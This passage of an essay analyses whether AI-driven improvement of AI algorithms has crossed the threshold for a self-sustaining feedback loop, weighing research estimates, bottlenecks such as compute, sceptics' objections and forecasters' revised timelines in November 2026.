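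Progress can accelerate slowly even above the threshold. The company above the threshold needs nearly four years to make its algorithms a thousand times as efficient. Its second doubling in efficiency takes only 12 days less than the first, a difference an observer would struggle to notice.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derived a closely related threshold and added a delay, like the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If each gain leads to another 1.2 times as large after a six-month development cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most 44% a year, however hard the researchers work within each cycle.

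### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues needed values for r, u and v to compare real AI progress with the threshold. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Data from past models suggest that, with training compute fixed, algorithms have to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. For r, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments had each roughly tripled every year. On that assumption, efficiency grew as fast as the effort going into it, so r equals 1.

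With these values, one more point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15% better, so that point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point, which would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which compounds at about 9% per point over 16 points. If the fourfold figure is too high, as Cunningham and colleagues also think, the loop is weaker still.

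Other reasonable inputs can reverse this comparison. One estimate they cite, which includes improvements at every stage of training, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which a gain of 9% would pass. But effort may also have grown much faster than they assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

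The 9% figure is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight of the 16 points had made researchers only 1.3 times as productive, the last eight would have supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, at about 15% each. The loop could then have been far below the threshold in 2025 and close to it by mid-2026, even though the average would still be 9%.

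### What a doubling of progress implies

METR later found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, which makes a strong loop more likely but doesn't show that the condition holds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's figures to estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If we again assume that better algorithms supplied 60% of the earlier growth in ability, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.2 times as fast to produce that speed-up. If algorithmic progress at first rises in proportion to research effort, effort has also risen about 2.2-fold.

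Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 5% per point, far below the threshold. If nearly all of it came with the last four points, the gain is 21% per point, which is above the threshold. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up is compatible with both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much each new model raises research productivity compared with the one before.

Burtsev writes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company with many talented researchers can progress quickly while still below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, and progress just above that threshold may look like an ordinary good year.

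The condition also assumes fixed compute, but Anthropic's compute was growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Taking that into account, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's guess of 80%. If AI accounted for half of a doubling in the pace of progress, progress would have been only about 1.3 times as fast as without AI. His argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so actual figures for its research compute could strengthen or weaken it considerably.

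Buying compute because AI has become more useful is a smaller version of the economy-wide feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues include it in a wider version of their condition, but expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. It also depends on investors, who still fund much of AI companies' spending.

### Compute, judgement and data

Even if the loop is strong enough today, it could weaken as AI improves. Multiplying one input to research helps less and less when the others stay fixed, so u may fall.

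Compute for experiments is the most obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. If AI made research labour ten times as productive while this compute stayed fixed, research would go about 3.5 times as fast under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55. Research would go no faster if every idea needed a fixed amount of compute to test and the company was already using all it had.

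Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on the September paper, tried in 2025 to measure how easily labour can replace compute from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of the two. Their results were inconclusive. Labour and compute could replace each other fairly easily in one version of their model, but not in another, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

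The need for human judgement is another limit, though the evidence suggests AI's judgement is improving. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions made during AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But making one good decision is easier than directing a project for months, and an outside group might have chosen different decisions to compare.

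The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, but AI could help more with the later stages of training, for instance by designing new tasks for models to practise on.

Some algorithms also help only when a company trains larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected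 to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

### Ceilings and temporary spurts

AI helps most where a quick test can check the result, so it will probably improve some parts of AI development much faster than others. Suppose training has two stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and no improvement to that stage alone can raise the gain above 2. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could also improve the other stage.

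Individual components can also reach limits. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may improve much further, so it matters a lot which ones AI is improving.

METR has measured one case of this kind, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. Still, it fits what Cunningham calls the apple-picking model, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then find very little more.

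The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at tasks with clear tests, including optimising algorithms, but improve much less at work where success is harder to check. The loop would sustain itself, but it would affect most of the economy much less.

### Harder ideas and cheaper researchers

The best-known evidence against a self-sustaining loop comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. By then, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the notation above, this means φ is well below 1.

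The returns to research can still be above one. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Each doubling of the number of researchers went with about five doublings of the technology, which makes r about 5. Chip progress didn't run away, because u was small: better chips did little to increase the supply of chip researchers.

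Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that software could be different once AI can do all the research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much AI research, without anyone hiring staff or building factories. Research effort then rises at least as fast as efficiency, so progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson thought past software progress made this plausible. But the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts r at almost exactly 1, with a wide margin of error, so we can't use it to determine whether they are right.

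Their case also depends on how much of research consists of thinking. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their money efficiently, u equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, a measure of how valuable better AI researchers are relative to more of them. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point on the index is worth about as much as 16 to 35% more AI researchers.

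At the top of that range, the loop would sustain itself only if more than half of research spending went on running AI researchers, while at the bottom even spending everything on them would fall slightly short. If experiments take 45% of spending, as Greenblatt's exponents would imply, full automation could narrowly pass the threshold with the most favourable value of γ but would fall far short with the least favourable. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since compared the company's use of AI agents with its labour costs, which is the kind of measurement the calculation requires.

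### A loop through several companies

The calculation so far treats each company separately, although AI companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and use the same software. Burtsev shows that sharing can put a whole industry above the threshold even when each company alone is below it. For example, suppose each of two companies gets back 0.7 of any gain through its own research, plus 0.4 of any gain the other makes. Either company's gains would fade without sharing, but with it the two together get back 1.1 times each gain, so progress accelerates.

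This possibility matters for the question of local takeoff because, if the industry crossed the threshold in this way, the companies would accelerate together. A company that cut itself off from the others would drop back to 0.7. Secrecy would help a company keep its lead but could also stop the acceleration. A single project could outgrow the rest only if its loop could sustain itself without outside help.

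### Three sceptics

In the condition, φ already accounts for David Thorstad's argument that good ideas get harder to find. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has usually brought only steady, roughly linear improvements in what AI can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits this pattern, since each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. But a scale that rises slowly can still measure large changes in usefulness. If every point on the index were counted as two, v would double and u would halve, leaving their product the same. Without evidence about how much each point helps with research, Thorstad's observation therefore doesn't show whether the loop would sustain itself. His objection that the slowest component can hold back all the others seems stronger, because it gives a reason for u to fall just as AI becomes very good at everything else.

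The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to stay very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive AI results, and that the industry needs exponentially more resources just to keep up its pace.

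Naam estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That is much lower than the estimate from Anthropic's staff survey, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it has to be. With Cunningham and colleagues' other values, Naam's estimate would mean that those 16 points had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is possible, given how unreliable staff surveys are, but it fits poorly with METR's central estimate. In September, before METR reported that Anthropic had sped up, Naam also wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report doesn't refute him, because a single speed-up need not lead to runaway acceleration. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

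Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, describes the process as lossy in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that AI is making research much easier, and in March he expected a year or more of rapid progress, but he doesn't think this leads to a fast takeoff. Burtsev's model accounts for such losses by including the fraction of each potential gain that survives testing, training and release. If each gain would lead to another 1.5 times as large in a perfect process, losing 40% reduces that to 0.9 and the loop fades, while losing 30% leaves 1.05, just enough for the loop to sustain itself. Losses therefore make Lambert's conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, and companies are working hard to reduce them.

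### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report led several well-known forecasters to expect very capable AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, which produced the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts the most. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Even his version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

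On 10 November the group announced that all its forecasters now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

They used several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line and reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. It doesn't assume that AI will speed up progress any further, so the forecast could be right even if the loop is below the threshold. The threshold matters more for what happens after a superhuman AI researcher exists. Another method extends the rise in how much each index point helps with research, and gives July or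 December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on METR's report or on productivity gains that staff reported themselves. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It also couldn't say with confidence why its earlier model had been so wrong. Cotra reached a similar date with a simpler calculation, in which a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cunningham and colleagues were trying to test whether it does compound.

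Paul Christiano had been the leading defender of gradual takeoff, but in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that time nearer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His forecast is consistent with his old argument that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was good at it, because he now thinks the mediocre stage could be almost over.

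The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities that people have. In November he published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030, then answered its critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He still thinks the lack of those abilities makes the models less productive.

Others changed their forecasts less or started from different ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long expected slower progress, debated Kokotajlo later that month in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*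 (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

| Forecaster | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | About a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
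| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 possible, but below 50% |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029; full automation most likely around 2040 |

These forecasts concern different events, and some assume that nobody slows development down, so the dates are not directly comparable. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed less than their dates suggest. Both thought governments needed a serious plan even if the chance was only 20%.
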